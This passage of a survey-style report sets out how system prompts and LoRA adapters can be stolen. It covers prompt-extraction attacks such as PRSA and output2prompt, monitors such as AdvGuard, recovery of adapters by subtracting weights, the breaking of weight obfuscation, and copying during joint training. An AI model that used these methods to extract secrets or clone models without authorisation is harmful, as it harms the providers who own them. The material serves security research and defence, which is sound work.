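*Just Ask* (2026) has the same weakness. It describes an AI agent that develops its own extraction strategies, and reports that the agent succeeded on all 41 commercial models it attacked. An extraction counted as a success if its consistency score was at least 0.7. In one case the researchers could compare the extracted prompt with one taken from a published software package. The wording differed, but the meaning was the same.

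### Filters, monitors and unreadable prompts

A filter on the model's output doesn't depend on the model following instructions. In the table it protected Gemma-2 far better than instructions did, but Das and colleagues didn't adapt their attacks to the filter. When Hui and colleagues adapted PLeak to a filter that removed every sentence that also appeared in the prompt, it still recovered 30% of the Poe prompts exactly, because the model had returned them in an altered form that the filter didn't match.

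Filtering would also be awkward for the hospital. If the prompt contains standard advice that every letter must include, a correct letter repeats part of the prompt, and a strict filter would block it.

A defender can also monitor the queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGuard, a monitor for attacks that are spread over several queries, each harmless by itself. A classifier first checks each query alone. If the query passes, AdvGuard links it to the most similar earlier query, provided the two are similar enough. A small neural network then classifies the pattern of links as resembling an attack or an ordinary conversation.

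On a mix of attacks and harmless queries, AdvGuard caught at least 91% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless queries. Nayan and colleagues also used it to protect models against PLeak and against LeakAgent, a program that learns from the responses it gets. Exact recovery of the prompt fell to 1% or less, though the full prompt still appeared somewhere in the output in up to 9% of cases. At 100 letters a day, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would stop about three legitimate letters daily. The rate could be higher in a hospital, where discharge notes resemble one another more than most people's queries do. Nayan and colleagues did not consider attackers who work together through several accounts.

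A company that controls its model can also replace the prompt's text with an unreadable soft prompt, which a thief would have to copy like any other adapter. Yang, Zeng and colleagues compared seven defences and found that soft prompts and output detection protected prompts better than added instructions did, but made the applications work less well. Their defence keeps the readable prompt and adds a short sequence of trained vectors after the secrecy instruction, so that the model continues to attend to that instruction. It resisted leaks about as well as two methods that replace or encode the whole prompt, and its average usability score was over 33% higher than theirs.

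### Guessing a prompt from one answer

These defences help little against an attacker who never asks for the prompt. In *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Sha and Zhang (2024) tried to reconstruct a prompt from a single answer. They trained a classifier to tell whether the prompt had asked a plain question, given the model a role to play or included solved examples. It was right for 83% of ChatGPT's answers to one set of questions, where guessing would score 33%. Other classifiers identified which of 15 roles the prompt had used, with 73% accuracy, or how many examples it contained, with 61% accuracy. Finally, Sha and Zhang asked ChatGPT what question could have produced the answer, and added the predicted role or some invented examples to that question.

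They measured how similar the reconstructed prompt was to the original and how similar the two prompts' answers were. For prompts with a role, the cosine similarity was 0.80 for the prompts and 0.70 for the answers. Leaving out the classifiers lowered the similarity of the answers to 0.62, so knowing the role helped. For prompts with examples, the classifiers made the results worse, as the similarity of the answers was 0.52 with the invented examples and 0.71 without them.

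The role classifier's accuracy may also overstate how much it learned about prompts. ChatGPT had chosen a suitable role for each question, so a question about films would tend to be paired with a film critic. When Sha and Zhang assigned roles at random, accuracy fell from 73% to 9%, barely above the 7% expected from guessing. The classifier seems to have inferred the role from the topic. In the hospital's case, this would reveal only that the application writes medical letters.

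Sha and Zhang also tested defences. An instruction not to give away the prompt lowered the similarity of the stolen prompt's answers from 0.77 to 0.58, but it also changed the application's own answers, which had a similarity of only 0.72 to the undefended ones. Having ChatGPT reword each answer kept the answers much closer to the undefended ones, at 0.98, but the attack was still almost as successful, at 0.69. A hospital that used rewording would have to check that a reworded letter still gave the right dose.

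*On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts* (2025) points out that earlier research mostly tested academic datasets, not prompts people had written for actual use. Sha and Zhang's questions came from two such datasets.

### Training a model to work backwards

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a network to run the process in reverse. Their method, output2prompt, starts from prompts that the attacker already knows. The attacker collects 64 outputs for each and trains a small language model to predict the prompt *x* from the outputs *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>n</sub>, that is, to maximise

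*p*(*x* | *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>n</sub>)

Processing all 64 outputs together would take a lot of memory, because a standard network compares every token with every other. Zhang and colleagues had the network encode each output separately and then join the results, which cuts the memory for this step by a factor of 64 and loses little accuracy. Training took four hours on one graphics processor.

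The attack on an application needed only four questions about what it was and what it could do. Each question produced a list of 16 items, for 64 outputs in all. Because the questions were harmless, a filter for malicious queries would not catch them.

The method rarely recovers a prompt word for word. On short user prompts to a LLaMA chat model, 21% of its reconstructions were exact, though their average cosine similarity was 0.967. The high similarity is limited evidence of accurate recovery, since handwritten extraction queries averaged 0.858 on the same test without recovering any prompt exactly.

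Zhang and colleagues therefore also used GPT-4o to judge whether the original and the reconstruction would probably produce similar outputs. The answer was yes for 99% of system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written for the experiment in the same style as the training data, and for 65.5% of 29 prompts from real GPT Store applications, which the researchers ran through OpenAI's API. The paper reports a success rate above 75% on new collections of prompts, but without further training only one of the four collections in its tables reached that level.

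The method can also find an instruction only if the outputs contain traces of it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that makes the model change roles when the user enters a particular word, so someone who never enters that word sees no sign of the second role. An outsider who asks the hospital's application to describe itself would probably miss a rule that applies only to pregnant patients, but the hospital's own letters would show the rule in use.

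### A working substitute

Marketplaces often show buyers one example of a prompt's output, far fewer than the 64 that output2prompt uses. PRSA, a method by Yang, Li and colleagues, works from one input and its output.

Before the attack, the attacker collects about 50 public prompts for each type of prompt, such as emails or advertisements, and has a language model guess each one from an example. The attacker runs the guesses and asks a model how the results differ from the originals, for instance in tone, structure or intended audience. The attacker records the differences that matter most, and over several rounds builds a list of what guesses tend to miss for that type of prompt. To steal a secret prompt, the attacker has the model check the one available output for each item on the list and write instructions to match.

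The guessed prompt usually contains details of the example it was based on. A guess based on one discharge letter might instruct the model to write to a patient with pneumonia. PRSA finds words in the guess that are close in meaning to nouns in the input, tests what happens when it removes them, and blanks out the ones that don't belong. This turns the guess into a template that works for other patients.

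Yang, Li and colleagues count a stolen prompt as successful if its outputs are similar enough to the original prompt's, even if the two prompts share no sentences. The similarity scores must be at least 0.75 for meaning, 0.75 for grammar and 0.9 for structure. Because a language model gives different answers to the same query, they scale these scores by how similar the original prompt's outputs are to each other.

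They bought 360 prompts from PromptBase, half for GPT-3.5 and half for GPT-4, and attacked 100 popular GPT Store applications described as having protective instructions. For comparison, they ran the earlier attacks and OPRO, a general method for improving prompts by trial and error.

| Method | Marketplace prompts for GPT-3.5 | Marketplace prompts for GPT-4 | GPT Store applications |
|---|---|---|---|
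| OPRO | 4.4% | 17.2% | 16% |
| Sha and Zhang | 6.7% | 17.8% | 14% |
| output2prompt | 8.3% | 8.9% | 39% |
| PLeak | Not applicable | Not applicable | 31% |
| PRSA | 31.7% | 46.1% | 52% |

The paper's headline figure for marketplaces, a rise in success rate from 17.8% to 46.1%, applies only to the GPT-4 prompts. Across all 360 prompts, PRSA succeeded on about 39%. Each successful theft cost about 12% of the average price for GPT-4 prompts and at most 2.1% for GPT-3.5 prompts.

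In the GPT Store, PRSA succeeded more often than PLeak, probably because protective instructions don't stop an application from doing its normal work. The developers of two applications confirmed the stolen prompts. One of the applications, Math, had over a million conversations, and its stolen prompt revealed a hidden feature that draws a story in text characters when a user enters 4 in calculator mode.

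PRSA works best when the output reflects the prompt more than the user's input. The hospital's letters reveal a lot about the prompt because they all follow the same layout and rules. A diagnosis code depends mostly on the patient's notes, so the instructions for assigning codes should be harder to infer.

The hospital also has far more than one example. OPRO did poorly partly because it needs several input-output pairs, and the hospital gains 100 a day. It could write its own prompt and revise it until the results were hard to tell apart from the company's letters. None of these studies tested an attacker with thousands of examples, so their success rates probably understate what the hospital could do.

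Yang, Li and colleagues tried two defences. Hiding half of each output lowered the similarity scores for meaning and grammar by more than 20%, but the text became hard to read once they hid more than 30%. Hiding text might suit a marketplace that shows samples, but a hospital needs the whole letter. They also put watermarks in the original prompts so that the owner could use the outputs to prove theft. The watermark appeared in none of the stolen prompts' outputs across the six categories they tested, most likely because PRSA writes a new prompt instead of copying the original.

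### Should prompts count as secrets?

The programmer Simon Willison argues that developers should treat system prompts as public. Zhang and colleagues agree that prompts "should not be seen as secrets" and advise against relying on their secrecy to prevent cloning. Hui and colleagues and both groups led by Yang instead describe prompts as intellectual property and look for ways to protect them. Sha and Zhang conclude that prompts aren't secrets but also call for better defences.

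Companies also disagree about how to treat prompt leaks. After Yang, Zeng and colleagues reported the leaks they found, Alibaba and Baidu rated them medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI acknowledged the report, but it says in its public policy that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because it can't fix them one at a time.

Security is the strongest reason to treat prompts as public. About 1.6% of the leaked prompts, or some 17 applications, contained access keys or similar credentials. One travel planner's prompt included the key to a mapping service. Another 4.7% contained material from private documents. If the developers had kept the keys on a server and let the application call the mapping service itself, the leaked prompt would not have contained a key. The same applies to permissions. Yang, Zeng and colleagues cite a flaw in the coding tool Windsurf,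 where attackers could use leaked instructions to misuse a poorly protected function and read private configuration files. Hiding the instructions better would not have fixed the function.

Moving secrets out of the prompt can't protect the prompt's own wording. The model needs the layout of the letter and the rules about advice to write the letter, and both show in the result. The company has to decide how much effort to put into keeping them secret. A defence that stops 99 attempts out of 100 would put off a curious patient. But if attempts were independent, someone who made 300 would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once, and the hospital has years in which to try.

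How much the company would lose also depends on where the thief can run the prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues ran each stolen prompt on the model the original was written for. Any customer can do that with GPT-4. A hospital that left the company would lose access to the company's model and the adapter, and would have to run the prompt on a different model.

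## Copying an adapter from a finished service or from released weights

When a company adapts a public model, only the adapter is secret, so a thief has much less to copy. Hu and colleagues showed with GPT-3 that a LoRA adapter can have 10,000 times fewer parameters than its base model.

A hospital trying to steal a company's adapter can calculate it exactly or almost exactly if the company hands over the adapted weights. If the company provides only the model's answers, the hospital has to train an imitation.

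### Subtracting the base

Companies often merge an adapter into the base before delivery, because a merged model runs as fast as the original. They add *AB* to *W* and ship the sum, *W′*, without *A* or *B*. A hospital that downloads the public base can undo this with one subtraction per matrix:

*W′* − *W* = *AB*

Suppose a small base matrix has rows (1.0, −0.3) and (0.5, 0.7), and the delivered matrix has rows (1.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.9). The difference has rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2). Its second row is half its first, so the difference can be written as a single column times a single row. The column (2, 1) times the row (0.1, 0.2) gives this difference, and so does the column (1, 0.5) times the row (0.2, 0.4).

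The hospital can't tell which pair the company trained, but the model behaves the same with either. Given the input (1, 1), both add 0.6 and 0.3 to the output.

Singular value decomposition finds a suitable pair of factors for a full-sized matrix. It also shows the adapter's rank, just as it shows a model's width from logits.

Subtracting the base model's weights can also turn a fully fine-tuned model into an adapter. In *PHLoRA*, Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025) did this with Amazon's Nova models, using no training data. Their aim was to serve many fine-tuned models cheaply, not to steal them. Full fine-tuning changes a weight matrix in many directions, so they kept only the 32 strongest, which accounted for 35 to 44% of the change, measured by squared singular values.

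That was enough for most tasks. On medical exam questions, the extracted adapters scored 60.8%, 64.1% and 70.0% on three sizes of Nova, slightly more than the 60.5%, 63.4% and 69.4% of the fully fine-tuned models. The largest loss was on questions about financial reports, where exact matches on the biggest model fell from 62.5% to 55.2%. The medical result may overstate how well extraction works. The base models scored near zero because the prompts didn't specify an answer format, so fine-tuning may have taught them mostly the format, which probably takes few directions to store.

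A hospital that already runs the merged model can subtract the base to get a much smaller file, which it can attach to any copy of the public base, combine with other adapters or pass to someone else. Extracting this file adds no ability that the merged model lacks.

### When the base is secret

Without *W*, the hospital can't isolate the adapter by subtraction. Vasani and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly work when only the fine-tuned weights are available. The merged matrix alone doesn't determine which part is the adapter, since moving any low-rank piece between the base and the adapter leaves their sum unchanged.

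An attacker can recover a base model's weights from several models made by merging adapters into it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, average the merged matrices to get a rough estimate of the base. They subtract this estimate from each matrix and keep only the strongest directions of the difference as an estimate of that model's adapter. They then subtract the estimated adapters from the merged matrices, average again to get a better estimate of the base, and repeat until the estimate stops changing much.

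The method requires each adapter's rank, which can also be worked out from the merged files. Subtracting one merged model from another cancels the base and leaves the difference between their adapters. The rank of this difference is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. Horwitz and colleagues compared every pair of merged models and worked out the ranks correctly in hundreds of combinations.

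Five merged models were enough to recover the base weights of an image classifier and of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The typical error per weight in the image classifier was about 0.00000001. The language model Mistral 7B required 12 models after one kind of fine-tuning and 8 after another. Its calculation took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors. The researchers were mainly worried that someone could undo safety training this way, and they knew of no defence.

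For a company with a proprietary base, this makes merged weights riskier with each added customer. One hospital couldn't separate the base from its adapter, but a dozen hospitals that pooled their files might be able to, and so might an intruder who obtained all the files. They could then subtract the base from each file to get that hospital's adapter. If all the adapters shared some change, such as a shift toward medical language, the recovered base would include it. The method also doesn't cover models that the company fine-tuned in full.

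### Scrambled weights

A company may want its model to run on the hospital's machines without letting the hospital read the weights. It can use a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't inspect. Some recent NVIDIA server processors can protect a whole model this way, but much of the hardware in use can't. Many designs therefore keep only the light calculations inside the protected area. They scramble the weights, send them to an ordinary graphics processor for the heavy multiplication, and unscramble the result inside the protected area.

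Early schemes rescaled the columns of each weight matrix and shuffled their order. Fine-tuning barely turns a column, though, so each scrambled column still pointed in nearly the same direction as one in the public base, and attackers could match them up. A 2025 scheme called ArrowCloak tried to prevent this by also adding a different multiple of one secret vector *v* to every column:

*w̄*<sub>i</sub> = *p*<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> + *q*<sub>i</sub> *v*

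where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the original column and *p*<sub>i</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub> are secret numbers.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) broke the scheme by exploiting the *v* that every column shares. If only the third entry of *v* were non-zero, then apart from rescaling, the mask would change only the third entry of each column, and an attacker could match columns by their other entries. For any other *v*, an attacker can find the shared direction with singular value decomposition and remove it from every column.

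The attack used only the public base and the scrambled weights, with no queries or training data. On image and text classifiers, the rebuilt models gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4 to 99.5% of test inputs. Using more secret vectors weakened the attack. On a sentiment task with two possible answers, agreement fell from 95.5% with 64 vectors to 48.1% with 512, which is no better than chance. But each added vector increases the storage and computation needed in the protected area, and the attacker could still undo nearly all of the shuffling.

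*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one method to attack five published schemes, including ArrowCloak. For schemes that rescramble the weights every few rounds, the attacker compares at least four versions to separate the weights from the changing masks. The attacker then fine-tunes the result on at most 1% of the original amount of task data.

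Across ten combinations of model and task, the copies averaged just over 90% accuracy against each scheme. An attacker with the unscrambled weights averaged 91.1%, and one with only the public base and the same task data averaged 62.5%. Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger scheme that mixes columns and rows together. It cut the copies' average accuracy to 62.2%, but they tested it only against the attack they designed for the older schemes.

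These attacks work only if the attacker has the public base model to match against. As with Wen and colleagues' attacks, a hospital that supplied the training data could train its own adapter instead. Scrambling is therefore more useful against an intruder, or when the company trained the adapter on examples the hospital has never seen.

### Adapter files and soft prompts

If the company delivers the adapter as a separate file, a thief can copy it and load it onto the public base model without subtracting anything.

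A soft prompt is the same kind of target. Twenty vectors for a model of width 4,096 contain 81,920 numbers, or about 160 kilobytes at two bytes each. *PromptCARE* (2023) proposes watermarks for proving that a rival service has reused a prompt without permission, and it covers soft prompts as well as readable ones. Subtracting the base model's weights can't recover a soft prompt, because the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. But any machine that runs the adapted model needs the vectors, so if the hospital runs the model in the open, it has them.

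Both kinds of file depend on the base model. A soft prompt for a model of width 4,096 doesn't fit one of width 5,120. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) describes a way to move a LoRA adapter to a different language model without any data, using the strongest directions in both models' weights to translate it. A thief could use this to move a stolen adapter to a better public model. It wouldn't work for an adapter made for a base model whose weights are secret, because the translation needs those weights.

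### Training a copy of the adapter from answers

When the company hosts the model, the hospital sees neither the adapter nor the merged weights. It can still download the public base, add a new adapter and train it until the copy's answers are similar to the hosted model's. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on image classifiers. Each target was a public vision model with a rank-4 LoRA adapter for one task, such as telling bird species apart.

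The attacker has no real images from the task but knows the names of the classes. A language model writes varied descriptions of each class, and an image generator turns them into pictures. The attacker first trains a copy without querying the victim, using ten pictures per class, each labeled with the class it was meant to show.

After that, the attacker generates new pictures in rounds and has the copy classify them. If the copy assigns a picture its intended class with at least 95% confidence, the attacker keeps that label without querying the victim. From the remaining pictures, the attacker sends the victim those the copy is least certain about. The copy then trains on both groups. During training, its own predictions gradually adjust the labels, which helps when the generator has produced a picture of the wrong bird.

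Wang and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per attack and compared the results with those of Knockoff Nets, which drew its queries from three million public images. They defined the success rate as the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's.

| Task | StolenLoRA, same base | Knockoff Nets, same base | StolenLoRA, different base | Knockoff Nets, different base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 83% | 81% | 57% | 8% |
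| 256 kinds of object | 95% | 91% | 69% | 44% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 97% | 93% | 76% | 49% |
| 101 kinds of food | 88% | 91% | 49% | 16% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 89% | 77% | 62% | 14% |

The highest success rate was 96.60% for a copy on the same base model and 76.09% for a copy on a different one. The paper's abstract, however, gives a rate of up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios", meaning with a different base model.

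Knowing the base mattered more than the choice of attack. With the same base, the 2019 method came close to the new one on most tasks and beat it on food, but with a different base it was far behind. Selecting queries by disagreement also helped most with a different base, where it beat random selection on all five tasks. With the same base, random selection did better on birds and flowers.

Success rates may have fallen with a different base partly because of the mismatch and partly because the attacker's alternative model was a worse starting point, since it had trained on fewer images, without labels. The success rates also include whatever the copy learned from the base and the generated pictures, which the attacker could have had without querying the victim.

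Withholding scores gave uneven protection. When the victim returned only labels, the accuracy of the copied bird classifier fell from 75.4% to 67.0% with the same base and random selection. The copied object classifier, which used a different base, improved from 51.8% to 56.7% when it received only labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that plain labels may have kept the copy from overfitting to the generated pictures.

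They also tested a defence that uses two adapters. The company trains both to do the task well, but rewards them for giving different probabilities:

*L* = *L*<sub>A</sub> + *L*<sub>B</sub> − *λ* KL(A‖B)

*L*<sub>A</sub> and *L*<sub>B</sub> are the adapters' errors on the task, KL measures how much their predictions differ, and *λ* sets the weight given to that difference. The service picks one adapter at random for each query, which gives the attacker inconsistent answers to learn from.

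On the bird task, this defence cut the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy on the same base from 70.9% to 20.8%. Copies made with the disagreement-based attack lost only 9.6 percentage points with the same base and 14.3 with a different one. The defence would also be awkward in a hospital, since the same notes could receive different diagnosis codes if submitted twice.

None of this evidence comes from language models. The attack should carry over best to assigning diagnosis codes, because the codes have public names and a language model can write made-up patient notes for each, much as GPT-3.5 wrote inputs for Wen and colleagues. Writing discharge letters involves no short list of classes to generate examples from, and no intended labels for the attacker to check against.

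### What scores reveal about an adapter

A hospital that can see the service's scores can compare them with those of the public base. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, sent the same inputs to both and subtracted the base's scores from the service's. PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, covers methods such as LoRA and soft prompts. The subtraction resembles the one for merged weights, but it gives only the adapter's effect on the inputs tested, not its parameters.

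A classifier used the size and pattern of these differences to guess how the company had adapted the model. It named the right type of adaptation in 8 of 12 tests on BERT and 21 of 24 on a related model, RoBERTa, where random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Guesses at a LoRA adapter's rank (low, medium or high) were less reliable. They were right in 8 of 9 tests on BERT but only 4 of 9 on a newer model doing the same task, which is consistent with chance. Rewriting the adapter with different factors offered no protection, because the outputs stayed the same.

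With labels alone, the method did no better than guessing. It also did poorly when the models wrote freely, even with full scores for every token. Once the service and the base model choose different words, their scores differ because of the preceding text as well as the adapter. When Yao and colleagues restricted Llama 3.1 to a one-token answer, the method identified the type of adaptation in all 36 tests and the rank group in all 27. A hospital might therefore learn more about the adapter's structure from the scores for a yes-or-no answer than from those for a long letter.

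The differences could also show whether two services used the same private adapter. Yao and colleagues tested this on a hard case, BERT adapters with the same task, base model, type and rank that came from separate training runs. On five services new to the method, a pair of measurements from the same adapter scored higher than a pair from different adapters 94% of the time (AUC 0.940). At the threshold chosen to catch 95% of true matches, the method wrongly matched 10% of the other pairs. The test covered only five services, and the confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.889 to 1.000. A hospital might use such a test to find out whether the company had sold another customer an adapter trained on the hospital's records, but it would need scores from both services.

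Knowing the structure barely helped rebuild the adapter. The next table compares copies made with the same number of queries on a task with three possible answers. Training costs are relative to the copy that used the inferred structure.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement with the original | File size | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original adapter | 72.2% | 100% | 10.2 MB | Not applicable |
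| Adapter with the inferred structure | 35.6% | 37.7% | 10.2 MB | 1.00 |
| Adapter with the true structure | 33.2% | 35.8% | 10.2 MB | 1.00 |
| Adapter with a wrong structure | 32.3% | 33.3% | 1.9 MB | 0.98 |
| Separate model made by distillation | 33.3% | 33.9% | 268.5 MB | 0.60 |
| Distillation, then conversion to an adapter | 51.7% | 56.3% | 10.2 MB | 4.46 |

Guessing would score about 33%, so the copy with the inferred structure had learned almost nothing. Using the true structure didn't help either. The only copy that scored clearly above chance was made by distilling the service first and then converting the result into an adapter, which took more than four times as much training.

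These copies may have failed because of how they were trained, rather than because the scores contained too little information. In another experiment by Yao and colleagues on the same task, adapters with an inferred structure agreed with the original 81% of the time, versus 79% for ordinary distillation. But inferring the structure used up queries, so in all three runs the attacker needed 200 queries to reach 80% agreement with structural inference and 100 without it.

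## Copying an adapter during joint training

When a hospital and a company train an adapter together, the hospital receives the unfinished model's predictions because it holds the labels. Training compares the model's prediction for a letter with the correct diagnosis code and adjusts the adapter to reduce the error. If the hospital won't reveal its codes, the company has to send it the predictions.

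Researchers have found several ways to keep the company from seeing the letters themselves, including splitting the model between the two parties, encrypting the letters, and dividing every number into random shares. Xie and colleagues attacked one design of each type and copied the company's adapter every time.

### Splitting the model

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, proposed a form of split learning called SAP. The company cuts its model in two and sends the hospital the lower part. The hospital runs its letters through this part, adds random noise to the results and sends them to the company. The company runs them through the upper part, which includes the adapter, and returns the output. The hospital uses its labels to calculate the loss, a measure of the model's error, and sends back the gradient, which measures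 how the loss would change if each number in the output changed slightly. The company then works backwards through its layers from this gradient to update the adapter.

If the output is a set of logits *z*, the gradient of the usual loss ℓ is

∂ℓ/∂*z* = *p* − *y*

where *p* holds the predicted probabilities and *y* is 1 for the correct code and 0 for the others. Suppose the model gives two codes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the first is correct. The hospital returns −0.3 and 0.3, and the negative entry tells the company which code was right. So the hospital's labels aren't well hidden, even though hiding them is the reason the company has to reveal its predictions. In *UnSplit*, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) showed that a server can infer the labels with perfect accuracy when the client hides only the output layer. They also showed that the server can build a working copy of the client's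 part of the model.

The letters are safer if the hospital holds more of the model. Shen and colleagues tested this on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, using RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters in 24 blocks of layers. When the customer held only the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and added no noise, an attacker recovered up to 100% of the text. When the customer also held the first six blocks, the attack failed on 59% of tokens, and with eight blocks it failed on 77%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases. Noise can replace some of these extra blocks, but it harms text generation. In *SAP*, the 2025 version, even the mildest noise cut Llama-3 8B's score on a question-answering task from 82.7 to 67.8.

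A company that wants to protect its weights would rather send fewer blocks. The 2023 paper assumes that the customer might try to learn about the company's model, but its experiments test only attacks on the customer's text. The 2025 version assumes that only the provider is curious.

*Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks by clients. Several clients trained an image classifier with a server that sent back gradients but never predictions. When the server kept two of the network's 11 layers, one attack produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.9% of test images. The best copy agreed on 94.8% when the server kept five layers and 72.5% when it kept eight.

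The best attack on five layers kept the lower layers that the server had handed out and trained the rest on 1,000 images from the task, without using the gradients. Training a whole network on the same images gave only 50.6% agreement, so most of the leak came from the layers the clients already had. A company that adapts a public base loses nothing by handing out the base's lower layers, but it still has to protect the adapter in the upper layers.

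### Encrypting the letters

*PrivTuner with Homomorphic Encryption and LoRA* (Li, Yu and Zhao, 2024) uses encryption that lets someone calculate with numbers they cannot read. For instance, anyone can add encrypted versions of 2 and 3 to get an encrypted 5, but only the holder of the key can decrypt it.

In PrivTuner, the hospital keeps the key and sends the company encrypted letters. The company runs its model and adapter on them and returns encrypted predictions. The hospital decrypts these, calculates the loss and sends it back unencrypted, and the company updates the adapter.

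That last step seems incomplete. The loss is a single number. To calculate a gradient from it, the company also needs values from inside the network, which it has only in encrypted form. The resulting gradient would be encrypted too, yet Li, Yu and Zhao describe an unencrypted adapter and an ordinary update.

They argue that working out the base weights from the predictions is computationally infeasible, and that even a client who breaks the rules learns nothing extra about the model. They did not test either claim with an extraction attack. The first claim concerns the base weights, not the adapter, which has far fewer weights to recover.

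Encryption makes the calculation much slower. With BERT-Tiny, a small version of BERT, one prediction on an eight-token text took 164 seconds with encryption and 0.067 seconds with ordinary LoRA. Breaking the encryption at that setting would take about 2<sup>66</sup> operations. Raising that number to about 2<sup>128</sup> doubled the prediction time.

Homomorphic encryption can also support an arrangement in which the company has no adapter that could be stolen. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025), the data owner directs the training of an open model, while remote machines do most of the calculation on encrypted data.

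### Dividing numbers into shares

Secure multi-party computation can work by splitting each secret number into random shares. In arithmetic that wraps around at 100, the number 42 could become 77 and 65, which add up to 142 and wrap to 42. Either share alone is a random number. Two computers can add secret numbers by adding their shares separately, but they have to exchange messages to multiply or compare the numbers.

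Those messages put a heavy load on the network during training. In *SecP-Tuning*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 970 gigabytes of communication for a single step of fully fine-tuning RoBERTa-large with 512-token inputs. Most of it came from backpropagation, which calculates gradients layer by layer.

Luo and colleagues use trial and error instead of backpropagation. The hospital places a soft prompt before the letter's vectors and splits the result into shares for two servers, which must not collude. The servers, which also hold shares of the company's weights, calculate shares of the prediction and return them. The hospital adds these together to read the prediction, calculates the loss and tries other prompts. A search program called CMA-ES generates a group of candidate prompts, finds those with the lowest losses and draws the next group from the region around them. This method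 and a less demanding approximation of attention together cut communication to 57 gigabytes per step.

In this design, the soft prompt belongs to the hospital, and the company's secret is its model. The company has no adapter to steal, so Xie and colleagues changed the design before attacking it. In their version, CMA-ES searches for changes to the company's LoRA adapter, and the hospital sees the logits for every candidate.

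### Fitting a copy to the answers

Let *θ*<sub>t</sub> be the adapter at step *t* and *X*<sub>t</sub> the inputs the hospital supplies. The hospital sees

*o*<sub>t</sub> = *g*(*X*<sub>t</sub>; *θ*<sub>t</sub>)

where *g* produces hidden representations or logits, depending on the design. Each revealed value that depends on the adapter is therefore the answer to a query. Because the base is public, the hospital can attach an adapter of its own, *θ̂*, run the same inputs and compare the results. It then adjusts *θ̂* to minimise

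Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖*g*(*X*<sub>t</sub>; *θ̂*) − *o*<sub>t</sub>‖²

over the last *K* steps it observed. This is least squares, the method people use to fit a line to a set of points.

Suppose a public layer multiplies its input by 3, and the adapter adds *θ* times the input. The hospital supplies 2 and sees an output of 7. Guessing *θ* = 0 gives 6, a squared error of 1, while *θ* = 0.5 gives exactly 7. Because *θ* is the only unknown, one output is enough to determine it.

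The adapter in the experiments had rank 4 and changed two matrices in each of RoBERTa-large's last eight blocks. The model's width is 1,024, so the adapter had 8 × 2 × 2 × 1,024 × 4 = 131,072 unknown parameters. For 32 sentences with two possible answers each, the logits provide only 64 numbers. Hidden representations provide 1,024 numbers per token, or 32,768 in total if the hospital sees only one token per sentence. That is still fewer than the unknown parameters, but a useful copy only needs to match the adapter's behaviour, not every parameter.

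Xie and colleagues tested two attackers. The passive one uses only the examples it supplies for training. The active one adds 512 public sentences to each batch to get more answers. These sentences are unlabeled and don't enter the loss, so they don't disturb the training. The company can't read the inputs but can count them, so it could limit the batch size. The attacker could still replace some of its own examples with public sentences and spread its queries over many steps, though the adapter would change slightly between steps.

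### How close the copies came

The experiments covered four tasks: classifying film reviews (SST-2) and customer reviews (Yelp) as positive or negative, sorting news items into four topics (AG News), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). For each task, the company first trained its adapter on 4,000 examples of its own, or 1,905 for RTE. The hospital then contributed 16 labelled examples per class, and joint training ran for 1,000 steps.

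The table gives the agreement between the finished adapter and copies made from a single step, averaged over three runs. The baseline is again the model that the hospital trained only on its own examples. The baseline figure differs for SecP-Tuning because that method produced a different adapter.

| Task | Design | Values revealed | Baseline | Passive copy | Active copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
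| SST-2 | SAP | Hidden representations | 90.6% | 99.2% | Not reported |
| SST-2 | PrivTuner | Logits | 90.6% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| SST-2 | SecP-Tuning, altered | Logits | 88.1% | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| Yelp | SAP | Hidden representations | 92.2% | 99.5% | Not reported |
| Yelp | PrivTuner | Logits | 92.2% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| Yelp | SecP-Tuning, altered | Logits | 90.2% | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| AG News | SAP | Hidden representations | 89.8% | 98.6% | Not reported |
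| AG News | PrivTuner | Logits | 89.8% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| AG News | SecP-Tuning, altered | Logits | 89.8% | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| RTE | SAP | Hidden representations | 72.4% | 93.0% | Not reported |
| RTE | PrivTuner | Logits | 72.4% | 66.7% | 87.8% |
| RTE | SecP-Tuning, altered | Logits | 72.0% | 69.1% | 82.9% |

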